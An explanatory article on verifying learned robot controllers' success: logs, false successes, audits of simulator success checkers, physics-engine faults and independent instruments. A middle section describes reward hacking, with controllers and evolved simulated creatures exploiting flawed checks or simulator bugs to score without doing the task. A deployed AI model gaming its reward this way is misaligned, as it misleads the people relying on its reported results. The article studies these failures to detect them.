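# How evaluators verify that learned controllers succeed: logs, instruments and direct observation

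## What a reported success claims

A learned controller is a program that turns a machine's sensor readings into the machine's next action, using rules learned in training rather than written by a programmer. It can control robot arms, cars, drones and walking machines. Research papers usually call it a policy. Engineers turn to training because such programs are hard to write by hand. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, attributes this to the difficulty of picking out what matters in a mass of sensor data and working out which motor commands should follow from it.

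One of the two main ways to train a controller is imitation learning. A person performs the task many times, often by teleoperation (controlling the robot directly, from nearby or remotely), while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. Training then adjusts the controller's internal numbers until its output for a given reading is close to what the person did. The simplest version is called behaviour cloning. Its best-known weakness, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is that small errors add up as the robot drifts slightly off the demonstrated paths, reaches situations that no demonstration covers, and makes more errors there.

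Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a reward (a number that scores the behaviour), and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Somebody therefore has to build a source of reward, which can take a lot of work for a physical task. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, lists avoiding reward design as a practical advantage of imitation. Many systems combine the two methods, training on demonstrations first and with reward afterwards.

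### One run and its record

A run, also called a rollout, episode or trial, is one attempt at a task, from the start to a verdict of success or failure. For example, a robot arm might be told to "put the cup on the tray". Someone sets out the cup and tray and starts the clock. The controller receives a camera image, the angles of the arm's joints and the instruction, and outputs a movement or a short sequence of movements. The motors carry it out, and the cycle repeats with new readings until the robot signals that it has finished, time runs out or a person stops it. Then a person or software decides whether the robot did the task.

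Evaluators repeat this $N$ times and write $s_i = 1$ if run $i$ succeeded and $s_i = 0$ otherwise. The success rate is the average, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i$. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which describes a way of training robots from video, uses a protocol of this form, with a standard starting arrangement and a fixed number of steps per run.

Suppose an arm's log shows 70 successes in 100 runs, and the software writes "success" whenever the gripper closed at the cup's starting position, the arm travelled to the tray and the gripper opened there. That rule doesn't include any measurement of the cup. A log is the system's own record of its sensor readings, commands and verdicts. Much of it is proprioception, a robot's sensing of its own joints, speeds and motor loads rather than of the objects around it. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), similarly points out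 that a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp on a mug. For the same reason, the evaluation in *HODAgent* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots that serve people, gives the outcome in the simulator priority over the robot's own report that it has finished.

### Four claims in one number

The sentence "it succeeded in 70 of 100 runs" contains four claims, any one of which can be false while the others are true: the cup ended up on the tray, it got there in an acceptable way, the controller rather than a person put it there, and this happens at the stated rate under the stated conditions.

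Suppose the cup slips out of the gripper halfway through a run and lands on the table, but the arm continues, opens over the tray and withdraws. The cup never reaches the tray, even though the motion was gentle, nobody touched anything, and another hundred runs would again give about 70 logged successes. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026), in a monograph also called *Physical AI*, classes delivered commands, completed trajectories and apparent grasps as intermediate events that matter only for the result they make possible.

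Whether an object "ended up" in the right place depends on when its position is checked. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate robots, counts a run as a success if the goal condition holds at any instant, even if the state later changes. Under that rule, a run succeeds even if the cup touches down on the rim of the tray and topples off a second later. The rule may be reasonable for a benchmark, but it would be a poor one for a café, where the cup has to stay on the tray.

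A robot might leave a cup upright on a tray without help in 70 of 100 runs, but crack the cup, sweep a glass off the table or need four attempts in the process. Gao and colleagues warn that a yes-or-no outcome can hide retries and excessive force, and that a 90% success rate with retries is a different result from 90% at the first attempt. Whoever sets the test decides how heavily to penalize such faults. In *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, an irreversible safety or protocol violation voids the run even if the robot later restores the correct arrangement.

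People watching the same run can disagree about whether it succeeded. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recall that three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went in, but the robot then hesitated above the table, set the cup down and tipped it over. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success. To prevent such disagreements, they recommend a success criterion, which is a written statement, fixed before the test, of what must be true for a run to count as a success. They recommend that the designer of the behaviour write it and someone else apply it, because a second person is more likely to find the gaps. For the cup it might read: "Within 60 seconds and at the first attempt, the cup stands upright and undamaged on the tray, the gripper has let go, and the robot has moved nothing else."

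That criterion still doesn't account for human help. If an operator took over for the last ten centimetres of the movement, the cup would still be on the tray, undamaged, and a photograph of the scene would look the same as one from an unaided run. An intervention is any act by a person during a run that changes what the machine does, from a takeover to a hint. The autonomous success rate is the share of all runs that the controller completes without an intervention. Setting the cup back on its mark between runs is human labour but not an intervention. Gao and colleagues ask evaluators to report resets and assisted successes separately, since a count that omits human effort overstates autonomy.

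Finally, the rate can mislead even if all 70 successes were real, careful and unaided. Perhaps the team stopped another 20 runs early because the arm was heading for the table edge, and left them out. Counting those runs lowers the rate from 70% to 58% (70 of 120). Or perhaps the cup always started on the same strip of tape, under the same lamp, and the rate would drop sharply with a taller cup. The Shanghai monograph asks evaluators to state the workload, starting conditions, number of trials, permitted assistance and stopping rules, and to keep aborted attempts in the record. It also gives a reason to check whether a rate applies to one step or the whole procedure, since a procedure of 50 independent steps that each succeed 98% of the time succeeds only about 36% of the time.

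### Verdict against truth

Manner and autonomy aside, suppose someone stood beside the table for all 100 runs and wrote down where the cup really was.

| | Cup on the tray | Cup not on the tray | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Log shows success** | 58 true successes | 12 false successes | 70 |
| **Log shows failure** | 4 false failures | 26 true failures | 30 |
| **Total** | 62 | 38 | 100 |

A false success is a run counted as a success although the robot did not do the task, which here means the runs with the dropped cup. A false failure is a run counted as a failure although the robot did the task, perhaps because a faulty finger sensor never registered that the gripper had opened. The reported figure is the true figure plus the false successes minus the false failures, or 62 + 12 − 4 = 70. The two errors offset each other, so a success rate can be right by accident. With 12 of each, the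 log would show the correct total of 62 but misclassify 24 runs.

How much a log's errors distort the reported result also depends on the controller. This log recorded 12 of the 38 failed runs, nearly a third, as successes. If a much worse controller got the cup onto the tray in only 10 of 100 runs and the log's error rates stayed the same, the log would show about 38 successes, three quarters of them false. The real gap between the two controllers would be 52 percentage points, but the logged gap would be 32. The error rates may also change, since one controller may fail in ways that the log detects and another in ways that it misses.

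The same table, with different columns, works for the other claims about a single run. If a person pushed the cup back within reach in eight of the 62 runs that ended well, the autonomous success rate is at most 54%, but the log as described would be the same.

In practice nobody has a record of the true outcomes, so researchers count a judge's errors against a reference verdict, a judgment that they treat as true. This verdict usually comes from a person who watched the run or a video of it. That person can also be wrong, so an "error" is strictly a disagreement with the reference. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of some 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) observe that papers report a method's rate of agreement with the human reference far more often than the reference's own error rate.

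### Why a wrong verdict matters beyond the score

Wan and colleagues set out how the verdicts reported in a results table are also used to select training data, rank controllers, provide reward, and permit or block actions while the machine runs. Wrong verdicts can therefore do more harm than a few errors in a table would.

A team might train its next controller to imitate the 70 runs logged as successes, but in twelve of those runs the arm moves to a tray while carrying nothing. The four false failures do less harm to training, since the team only loses some usable runs. In deployment, the danger is a wrong ranking. A team choosing between two controllers installs the one with the higher logged success rate, which may be higher because the log misses more of that controller's failures.

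Using logged success as a reward is the harder case, because training then acts on the log repeatedly. Suppose the arm can grip the cup carefully, which puts the cup on the tray 60% of the time and is logged as a success about as often. It can also close the gripper quickly beside the cup, sweep across and open, which never moves the cup but is logged as a success 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to reward, so the arm makes the empty sweep more often with each round of training. The logged success rate climbs towards 95% while the true rate falls towards zero, without any intent to deceive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the reward as implemented from the designer's intent, and gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task.

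This is usually called reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, as with a rule that checks the gripper but not the cup. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the surroundings allow the controller to bypass the task. For example, if the tray isn't fixed to the table, the arm can drag it over and tip the cup onto it. A better rule fixes the first kind of problem, while the second usually calls for a change to the surroundings, such as screwing down the tray or, in a simulator, fixing a bug.

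The table shows why this is a tendency rather than bad luck. Reported success rises with either true or false successes, so training on it increases whichever is easier to produce. The error rate on ordinary runs is therefore a poor guide to the error rate after training. Wan and colleagues point out that a judge can agree with people on ordinary runs and still fail on the runs that training moves towards.

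*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers used as rewards, notes, however, that a controller can exploit a systematic false success only if it can bring about whatever triggers it. If the log errs only when a passing lorry shakes the table, nothing the arm does can cause the error, so training has no behaviour to reinforce. Robotics also has few measurements of the problem's extent. According to Wan and colleagues, the controlled evidence on training against a learned judge comes mostly from language models, and nobody has yet run the corresponding measurement on robots.

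### Which evidence bears on which claim

No single kind of evidence supports all four claims. In the table below, a success checker is a hand-written rule that reads the state of the simulator or robot and returns success or failure. An automatic judge is a trained model that classifies a recording of the robot's attempt as a success or failure.

| Evidence | Claim it can bear on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
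| Success checker in a simulator | End state, and manner if the rule covers it | Holds for the simulated world only |
| Robot's own log | Manner (forces, timing, retries) | Often has no measurement of the object |
| Outside instrument, such as a scale under the tray | End state, sometimes manner | Cannot distinguish a person's help from the controller's work |
| Automatic judge of video | End state, sometimes manner | Depends on the camera's view and the model's training |
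| Human scorer | End state and manner | People disagree, and may favour a controller they recognise |
| Repeated trials | Rate under stated conditions | Inherits every error in the individual verdicts |
| Public demonstration | That the machine did it on that occasion | Weak on the rate, and on who was in control |
| Record of who was in control | Autonomy | No bearing on whether the task got done |

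Combining several sources of evidence helps only if they are independent, meaning that their errors have different causes. The Shanghai monograph notes that several estimates based on the same incorrect calibration can agree with one another and still be wrong. For example, if the arm and the log both take the tray's position from one badly aligned camera, the log will record a perfect placement when the cup lands ten centimetres to the left of the tray. A scale under the tray would reveal the error by showing no added weight.

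## Success rules in simulators, and what audits of them found

A simulator stores the position, angle and speed of every object, so a success checker can look up where a cup is without using a physical instrument or inferring it from the gripper. Wan and colleagues compare judges partly by the cost of a verdict, how early it arrives and how often one can request it, and a rule that checks the stored state does well on all three. Researchers therefore compare controllers largely on simulated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with an instruction, a starting scene and a checker. But the verdict can be wrong even when the rule uses the exact state. Audits published in 2026 found mistakes in the rules, in the instructions and scenes, and in the simulated physics.

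### From simulator state to verdict

A number called a seed fixes the starting scene. The simulator then advances in physics steps of a few milliseconds (4 ms in RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots), and one action by the controller spans tens of these steps. As the run proceeds, the checker reads the state $x_t$ and returns $c(x_t) = 1$ if its conditions hold and 0 if they don't. The run ends at the first 1, and the benchmark records a success. If no 1 appears before the time limit $T$, it records a failure. In symbols, the verdict on run $i$ is

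$$s_i = \max_{t \le T} c(x_t).$$

A single step is therefore enough.

Designers commonly test a checker on a scripted expert, a hand-programmed routine that receives the exact object positions from the simulator. In every RoboTwin evaluation, the expert attempts each scene first, and the benchmark keeps only the scenes in which it passes. This confirms that the task is possible and that the checker accepts one good way of doing it. It confirms little else, because a rule that returned success for every state would also pass.

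Expert runs can miss errors in a success checker, because learned controllers stop halfway or finish by a route that the expert never takes. In RoboTwin's "shake bottle" task, the checker returns success once the bottle is 3 cm off the table. Expert runs don't expose this because the expert always shakes the bottle. In another task, the robot has to pick up one bottle with each arm, and the checker rejects bottles held anywhere but the centre of the table. The expert always brings both bottles there, so its runs never trigger this rejection.

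### An audit that builds the missing states

Both examples come from *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* by Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who call a false success a "phantom success" and a false failure a "silent failure". They built SimAudit, an automated pipeline that looks for states where a checker's verdict doesn't match the task instruction, and ran it on 142 tasks from three benchmarks: RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 (household tasks, many of them in kitchens) and RoboDojo (which has both simulated and real-robot tests). SimAudit's four steps are called read, guess, stage and review.

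In the read step, a large language model receives the instruction, the checker's code and the expert's script if there is one. It writes down what must be true for the task to count as done, using only the instruction to keep the code from influencing its interpretation. It separately writes down what the checker accepts, based only on the code. In RoboTwin's "place object stand" task, for example, the robot must put an object on a stand. The code returns success whenever the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the commands to both grippers are "open". It doesn't check the object's height or whether the object touches the stand.

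The model then predicts up to four states in which the two descriptions would give different answers, whether the checker would pass each one, and which line of code is responsible. One state it predicted was the robot holding the object in the air above the stand and never putting it down.

To test a guess, the model writes a short program that tries to produce the guessed state in the unmodified simulator, using the benchmark's own robot motions where possible. In this case the program grasped a computer mouse, carried it over the stand, lifted it and commanded the gripper to open. The checker returned failure before the command and success one physics step after it. The run ended at that step as a success, with the mouse still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

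For the review, SimAudit repeats the run with cameras, and a separate model that reads images and text judges the pictures without seeing the code. A case counts only if the pictures show the disagreement and the state could arise through robot motion or through an object settling after its release. An object that the program teleported into mid-air doesn't qualify.

The model proposed 568 states, and in 183 of them the checker returned the predicted verdict. After review and the removal of duplicates, 61 defects remained in 49 tasks, 40 of them false successes and 21 false failures. Two people then confirmed all 61 and found no genuine defects in a random sample of 50 rejected candidates. They could see the checker's verdict and reviewed the two groups separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence than blind scoring would be, but it still makes a large number of false alarms unlikely.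 The audit does not estimate how many defects the model never guessed, so 61 is best read as a minimum. It averaged $0.78 in model calls and 18 minutes per task, so anyone who maintains a benchmark could run it.

### What the checkers got wrong

The mouse counted as placed because RoboTwin's checkers read the last value *commanded* to the gripper. A value above 0.8 counts as a release and one below 0.2 as a grasp. Fingers take time to move, so for the first few steps after an "open" command, the checkers register a release while the fingers are still closed. The run ends at the first success, so a success recorded during those steps stands. The robot's log has the same weakness, but here the simulator could have supplied the real state of the fingers. A separate audit, *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), confirms the behaviour, because its tool had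 to restore the commanded gripper values before it could reproduce RoboTwin's verdicts.

The same substitution can produce a false failure. In "place empty cup", the checker returns failure while the command is 0.7, even if the cup is standing on its coaster and the arm has withdrawn.

The early credit is sometimes harmless. Song and colleagues took ten RoboTwin defects in which the run had ended with the object still in the gripper, kept the "open" command on and let the simulation continue. In all ten, the object ended up in the right place. But the recorded run doesn't show whether the controller was about to let go, which would have completed the task a moment later, or would have frozen and left it unfinished.

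They assigned each of the 61 defects one main cause:

| Cause | Example | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | A lifted bottle counts as shaken | 17 | 0 |
| Proxy signal (a stand-in for the physical state) | A mouse in the gripper counts as placed | 10 | 6 |
| Loose geometry | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | 10 | 0 |
| Transient success | A toppling stack counts as stacked | 3 | 0 |
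| Unstated requirement | Bottles held away from the centre count as a failure | 0 | 15 |

A rule that tests too little counts some failures as successes, and a rule that tests too much does the opposite. A rule that relies on a stand-in signal can err either way. In the example of transient success, three blocks are stacked with an overhang that is within tolerance for each pair but too large for the whole stack. The checker returns success at the first step, but the stack is falling within 60 ms.

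The balance of false successes and false failures varied a lot between benchmarks. RoboCasa365 had 17 false successes and one false failure. Many of them came from shared placement code that tests only contact and horizontal distance, so fruit lying beside an overturned colander counts as being in it. RoboDojo had three false successes and nine false failures. One of its checkers rejects a figure 8 rotated by half a turn, although it looks exactly the same. RoboTwin had 20 false successes and 11 false failures. Simulated success rates are therefore inflated on some benchmarks, such as RoboCasa365, but not on others, such as RoboDojo.

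### Repairs and re-scoring

Song and colleagues repaired each checker in a fixed order. First, they corrected the measurements, so that a gripper counts as holding an object while its links exert force on the object, regardless of the command it was given. Next, they matched the success conditions to the instruction by adding missing conditions and deleting those the instruction doesn't mention. Finally, they required the conditions to hold continuously for one second, so that a toppling stack doesn't count as a success.

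They tested the repaired checkers on 1,233 expert runs, all of which still passed, and on the states that had exposed the 61 defects. The expert runs can reveal repairs that are too strict, and the defect-exposing states can reveal defects left unrepaired, but neither would reveal undiscovered defects. Replacing the rules with automatic judges would not solve this problem, since those also make errors.

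A program had built the defective states on purpose, so the team still had to measure how often real controllers reach them. They scored the same runs with the old and new checkers, and let each run continue past the old checker's first success. A controller that received credit early but went on to finish the task therefore still counted as successful.

| Benchmark | Tasks scored | Verdicts changed, by controller | Change in success rate, in points |
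|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | All 50 | 3.1% to 5.6% | −2.7 to −3.9 |
| RoboCasa365 | 13 with known defects | 0% to 6.1% | 0 to −3.8 |
| RoboDojo | 11 with known defects | 0.9% to 9.1% | +0.9 to +9.1 |

The highest figure, 9.1%, is for a controller called VPP on tasks chosen because their checkers were faulty. RoboTwin's 5.6% is a better estimate for a whole benchmark.

Errors on single tasks were much larger than these averages. In "click bell", the old checker relied on the simulator's record of contacts, which can include objects as much as 2 cm apart, so a gripper that stopped just above the bell got credit for ringing it. After the checker was repaired, the success rate of the controller X-VLA on this task fell from 95% to 20%. Another controller, π0.5, lost all its successes, and a third, LingBot-VA, kept all of them. In "move stapler pad", Evo-1 had no recorded successes but had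 actually succeeded in most runs. The old checker had failed it for leaving the stapler on the mat a few degrees away from a required angle that was not in the instruction.

The number of defects of a given kind was also a poor guide to how many false successes they caused. Stand-in signals were the most common kind in RoboTwin, but judging a grasp by contact instead of by the command removed only 15 false successes across five controllers, while presses counted without any contact accounted for 92.

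### What an unchanged ranking excuses

Despite all this, repairing the checkers did not change the controllers' ranking by overall average on any of the three benchmarks.

On RoboTwin, though, the order was unlikely to change. All five controllers lost between 2.7 and 3.9 points, and these losses were too similar to reorder most neighbours in the ranking. The two leaders were only 0.8 points apart, but both lost 3.1. On RoboDojo, which had ten layouts for each of 11 tasks, the order also stayed the same, but the leader, Rex-M1, rose from 39 successes in 110 runs to 44, while VPP rose from 33 to 43, reducing the lead from six runs to one.

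A stable ranking also doesn't make the success rates accurate. X-VLA's 95% would badly mislead someone who needs a robot that can ring a bell, whatever its rank. The checker's result would also mislead a team that used it as a reward, since training would push the controller towards hovering above the bell.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in a largely manual audit, *Faster and Better?*, that the ranking of controllers on single tasks can change too. They started from surprisingly good results for methods that make a controller respond faster by approximating its calculations, with no extra training. An approximation has no obvious reason to do a task better than the original, but on some tasks it scored higher. They compared π0.5 with three accelerated versions, plotted the objects' paths against the region in which the checker returns success, and traced suspicious gains back to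 the code. They found 22 bugs and four design limitations in seven benchmarks, including LIBERO, two LIBERO derivatives, RoboTwin and RoboDojo.

One of the bugs is in RoboTwin's "place shoe". The instruction asks for a shoe on a mat, but the checker also requires the toe to point in a particular direction. When Chen and colleagues removed that condition, the original controller's success rate rose from 65% to 74% and the fastest version's from 68% to 69%, which put the original ahead. The checker for "put bottles dustbin" had the opposite problem and counted a failure as a success. An accelerated version knocked a bottle off the table, and the bottle rolled into the region that counts as the bin. After the team added a condition that the gripper must have been above the bin just before the bottle entered, that version fell from 28% to 22%, while the original stayed at 24%. Gaps of a few points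 on one task could be partly luck, but the videos show that the checkers misjudged individual trials.

Both audits use the instruction as the standard for success, though a benchmark's designer might object that every demonstration in the training data shows the shoe's required direction. Using the instruction seems right for a robot that people will direct in words, but a repaired checker then measures a somewhat different skill from the one the designer meant to test.

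Some of the bugs changed the task before the robot moved. In one LIBERO-PRO task, the controller was told to "turn on the stove" while the checker required the stove to be off, because the software took the instruction from an outdated file name. Repairing the instructions in one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks raised π0.5's success rate from 0.4% to 53.2%. It also moved π0.5 from last place to first, but the change in rank means little because all four versions were within 0.2 points of each other before the repair and within one point after it. In a RoboCasa task, the objects could start on the same counter they had to be moved to, in which case the robot had succeeded before it started. Fixing this lowered π0.5's success rate from 20% to 0%.

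Even with a bug-free checker, the tolerance in a success rule can change which controller scores higher. In "scan object", the robot has to line up a scanner with an object to within a set tolerance. π0.5 trailed one accelerated version by 31% to 36% when the tolerance was 25 mm, but led by 58% to 50% when it was 50 mm.

### When the physics is wrong

A success rule can also be accurate about a simulation that behaves unlike the real world. RoboTwin gives many objects, including a desk fan, a default mass of 10 g. At that mass, the fastest version of π0.5 had a success rate of 61% in Chen and colleagues' tests, compared with 40% for the original. At a more realistic 600 g, a loose grip at the edge no longer held the fan, and the original led by 38% to 33%.

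Zhou and colleagues traced a fault in a RoboTwin run in which LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. Within a single physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The researchers' tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step, flags objects that start moving faster than gravity or the robot could cause, and replays the run exactly or with one setting changed.

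The physics engine, PhysX, had detected an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall, although a gap separated them. A fixed threshold in the collision code, which mishandles very small surfaces, caused the error. The typical false overlap was 21.5 mm. PhysX removes an overlap within one step of 4 ms, which implies a speed of 21.5 mm ÷ 4 ms, or about 5.4 metres per second. All 20 false contacts that the team had traced disappeared with the smaller threshold from a later version of PhysX.

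On five RoboTwin tasks that involve containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained such an event. When the team replayed the same actions and limited the speed at which the engine pushes objects apart, only 21 of the 40 became successes. Ten of 19 successes that also contained an event became failures, in some cases presumably because the can had originally flown up and landed back in the basket. Together, these changes raised the score from 83.1% to 87.3%. In fresh runs with the threshold repaired, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100, compared with 89 before.

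This fault affected a comparison between LingBot-VA and another controller, HyVLA. The reported success rates on the five tasks were 90.0% for HyVLA and 83.1% for LingBot-VA. In the repaired engine, HyVLA succeeded in 290 of 300 runs, which leaves no meaningful gap between them. On 39 other tasks, however, LingBot-VA's score hardly changed (719 successes in 780 runs, against 721). Runs on LIBERO and RoboCasa, which use a different physics engine, had few such events.

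The same fault affected the scripted expert. In "place can basket", the benchmark had skipped 22 scenes because the expert failed in them, and in 16 of those the engine had thrown the can out. RoboTwin's filter treated these scenes as impossible and removed them, which made the problem worse by hiding evidence of the engine fault.

### Controllers that exploit the simulator

LingBot-VA lost points because of the physics fault, but controllers can also gain from such faults, as researchers have known for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts from people who breed programs by varying them at random and keeping those with the highest scores. In the 1990s, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures to swim. His simulator computed motion with a simple method whose errors grew at high speed, and some creatures evolved to twitch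 small body parts very fast, which propelled them at impossible speeds.

In a later experiment by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Selection produced tiny bodies whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The engine pushed them back out, the same kind of correction that throws the can, and the repeated pushes carried them across the floor. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some of it produced a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator read it as zero, which earned a perfect score for a gentle landing.

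High scores did not always reveal that a creature had exploited the scoring rule. Peter Krcah scored jumping creatures by the height reached by the block that started lowest. Some scored almost ten times better than before. He found only by watching them that they were tall poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

A strange solution may also be valid. One team searched for the fastest way a simulated six-legged robot could walk at each possible combination of the shares of time its feet spent on the ground. The team assumed that the robot couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground, but it turned over and walked on its elbows, which the task did not rule out.

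Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were interesting, so the collection doesn't show how often such things happen. The experiments also used evolutionary selection based directly on the score. By contrast, a controller that learns only from demonstrations never receives the success check's result in training, so if it stops 2 cm above a bell and is still counted as successful, it has done so by accident.

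### Correct verdicts on an easy test

In one story in the collection, simulated animals had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best of them ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating, which worked because the experimenters had always alternated food and poison. The physics and scoring were correct, but the test didn't require the skill it was supposed to measure.

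Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, looked for the same weakness in five robot benchmarks. They trained a deliberately small controller with about 90 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while leading controllers often have billions. The small controller can't process language, but each benchmark draws its instructions from a fixed public list, so it receives a code for the task instead of the written instruction.

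The small controller scored 99.0%, 100.0%, 98.8% and 92.4% on the four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a benchmark meant to test whether robots can follow instructions. The best published results were 99.8%, 100.0%, 99.5% and 98.8%. Researchers report results on LIBERO more than on any other benchmark, with 79 papers doing so in March 2026 alone. The small controller reached about 60% on RoboTwin, where the best result was 96%, and 19% on RoboCasa, where the best was 79%, so those two benchmarks are much harder to pass this way.

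Jiang and colleagues tuned the small controller separately for each group of LIBERO tasks and reported the best of several versions, which somewhat inflates its scores. They conclude only that a high LIBERO score doesn't show whether a controller understands instructions, just as passing a written driving test doesn't show whether a person can drive, since they may have memorised the answers.

They also tested how far a score depends on the exact arrangement of the objects. CALVIN, another of the five, gives the robot chains of five tasks and always starts the blocks in the same positions. The team changed only these starting positions, keeping them within the range that the controllers had seen in training. X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks per chain to 3.14.

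## Robot logs checked against independent instruments

A physical robot's software has to estimate a cup's position from sensor readings, whereas a program in a simulator can look it up. Evaluators must therefore either trust the robot's log or measure the outcome separately.

### What a log contains

A typical log has one row for each moment, often ten or more per second. Each row holds the time, each joint's angle and speed, each motor's current, the controller's commands and sometimes camera images. Motor current rises with the force the motor exerts, so software can use it to estimate the load on the arm. *FINGR* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a particularly detailed set of readings from a robot hand that turns the layers of a Rubik's cube. Ten times a second, each finger supplies its joint angles, speeds and torques (turning forces), six touch-sensor readings and the position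 of its tip.

Many logs also include a "done" flag, which the software sets when it calculates from the other entries that the task is complete. The flag therefore adds no new measurement. Sometimes the controller under test sets it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 learning methods for robot hands, gives the example of Visual Dexterity, a system that turns objects to a target angle. Visual Dexterity measures the remaining error when the controller predicts that it has reached the goal and stops, so the controller determines when its own test ends.

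A failure shows up in the joint data only if it changes the forces on the arm or how the arm moves. If a full mug falls out of the gripper, the load on the wrist drops sharply. A 20 g paper cup held 60 cm from the shoulder adds only about 0.1 newton-metres of torque there, which gear friction can easily hide. Even perfect joint sensors could not detect some other failures. Once the gripper has opened and withdrawn, the arm moves the same way whether the cup stands, topples or rolls off the tray. A cracked cup weighs the same as an intact one, and the wrong bottle may weigh the same as the right one. Commands are even weaker evidence because, like RoboTwin's gripper values, they record what the software requested rather than what the fingers did.

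### How much the joint data can recover

Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, measured how many false successes a program could find from joint data alone. Bedi used a simulator because it was the only way to know the true outcome of each run. The two tasks were passing a cube from one robot arm to the other and inserting a peg into a socket. Bedi shifted and rotated the objects slightly at the start, varied their friction, and let a scripted controller run to the end, so the failures came from the simulated physics and not from edited labels.

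Bedi used a deliberately simple success check, based only on joint data, in place of the robot's "done" flag. For each task, Bedi kept 500 runs that had passed this check and compared them with the simulator's record of the objects. The check was wrong in 238 of the 500 cube runs (47.6%) and 159 of the 500 peg runs (31.8%). These rates are weak evidence about real robots because Bedi chose both the disturbances and the check.

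Bedi mainly tested whether further analysis of the data could find the errors. Bedi trained one classifier on 39 summaries of joint speed, such as each joint's peak speed, and another on three numbers from a camera image of the final scene: the object's horizontal position, its vertical position and the area it covered in the image. Bedi then tested both classifiers on 150 runs per task that were not used in training.

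| Task | Evidence | False successes found | True successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint data | 97% | 97% |
| Cube transfer | Camera | 99% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | Joint data | 65% | 81% |
| Peg insertion | Camera | 94% | 99% |

The peg percentages mean that the joint-data classifier caught 31 of the 48 false successes in the test set, and the camera classifier caught 45. A team that used the joint-data classifier to clean its training data would throw away 19 of 102 good runs, and 17 of the 100 runs it kept would be failures. With the camera classifier, it would throw away one good run, and three of the 104 runs it kept would be failures.

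Bedi regards even the joint-data figures as optimistic. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the speed differences that separated true from false successes were about one part in a thousand. The classifier could use them only because simulated runs are almost identical, and noise in a real robot's sensors would hide them. The cube failures were easy to detect because they also changed the load on the arm, and Bedi classes them as ordinary failures that a loose check had mislabelled. In the peg task, the scripted controller had access to the peg's true position and steered towards it, so its movements partly revealed how far the peg had been shifted. A learned controller's movements might not reveal this.

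In both tasks, the difference in joint speed was already present in the first 100 steps, when much of the task was still ahead, so the classifier may have recognised difficult starting positions more than failures. The study also covers only two tasks with one random seed, and its simulated images were easy to interpret because they had no glare and the object was brightly coloured. The camera's advantage in peg insertion is probably real, because the image shows the peg and the joint data doesn't, but the size of that advantage on real hardware is unknown.

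### Choosing and calibrating an instrument

To check a log on a real robot, the evaluator needs an independent measurement. The choice of instrument depends on the success criterion.

| Instrument | What it measures | Common sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Motion capture (cameras that track markers) | Position and angle of a marked object | A finger hides a marker, or someone bumps a camera |
| Force plate | Force on a surface over time | Vibration, slow drift of the zero point |
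| Scale | Weight resting on it | Cannot distinguish objects of equal weight |
| External camera | Appearance of the scene | Glare, hidden objects, a misleading angle |
| Energy meter | Electricity used by the equipment connected to it | Equipment outside the metered circuit |

A scale under the tray is a cheap way to check whether the cup is on it, and it shares no parts with the arm. It wouldn't show whether the cup is upright, so evaluators also need a camera if the success criterion requires that. A motion-capture system would measure both, but it is independent only if the controller doesn't use its readings.

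Calibration means measuring something already known. The evaluator puts reference weights on the scale, or places the cup at a dozen positions measured with a ruler, and compares the readings with the known values. The evaluator can subtract a constant error, and the remaining scatter gives the standard uncertainty, the typical size of an error in one reading. A second calibration after the test shows whether anything moved in the meantime. This happens easily. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) enlarged the frame around their robot partly because taking the hand in and out could disturb the motion-capture calibration.

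### Aligning the clocks

The robot and the instrument usually run on separate clocks. If an arm moves at half a metre per second, a clock offset of a tenth of a second puts its logged position 5 cm from its measured one. A scale might also register the cup's weight before the logged time of the gripper opening, and an evaluator could mistake the offset for an error in the log.

Evaluators often align the robot's log with an instrument's record by creating a sharp event that both devices record. For example, the arm taps the force plate before the run, and the evaluator shifts one record until the jump in motor current lines up with the jump in force. For a camera, the robot's software can switch on a lamp instead. A second tap at the end shows whether the clocks have drifted apart. Two clocks whose rates differ by 50 parts per million separate by 0.18 seconds in an hour, so aligning them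 once in the morning isn't enough for a full day.

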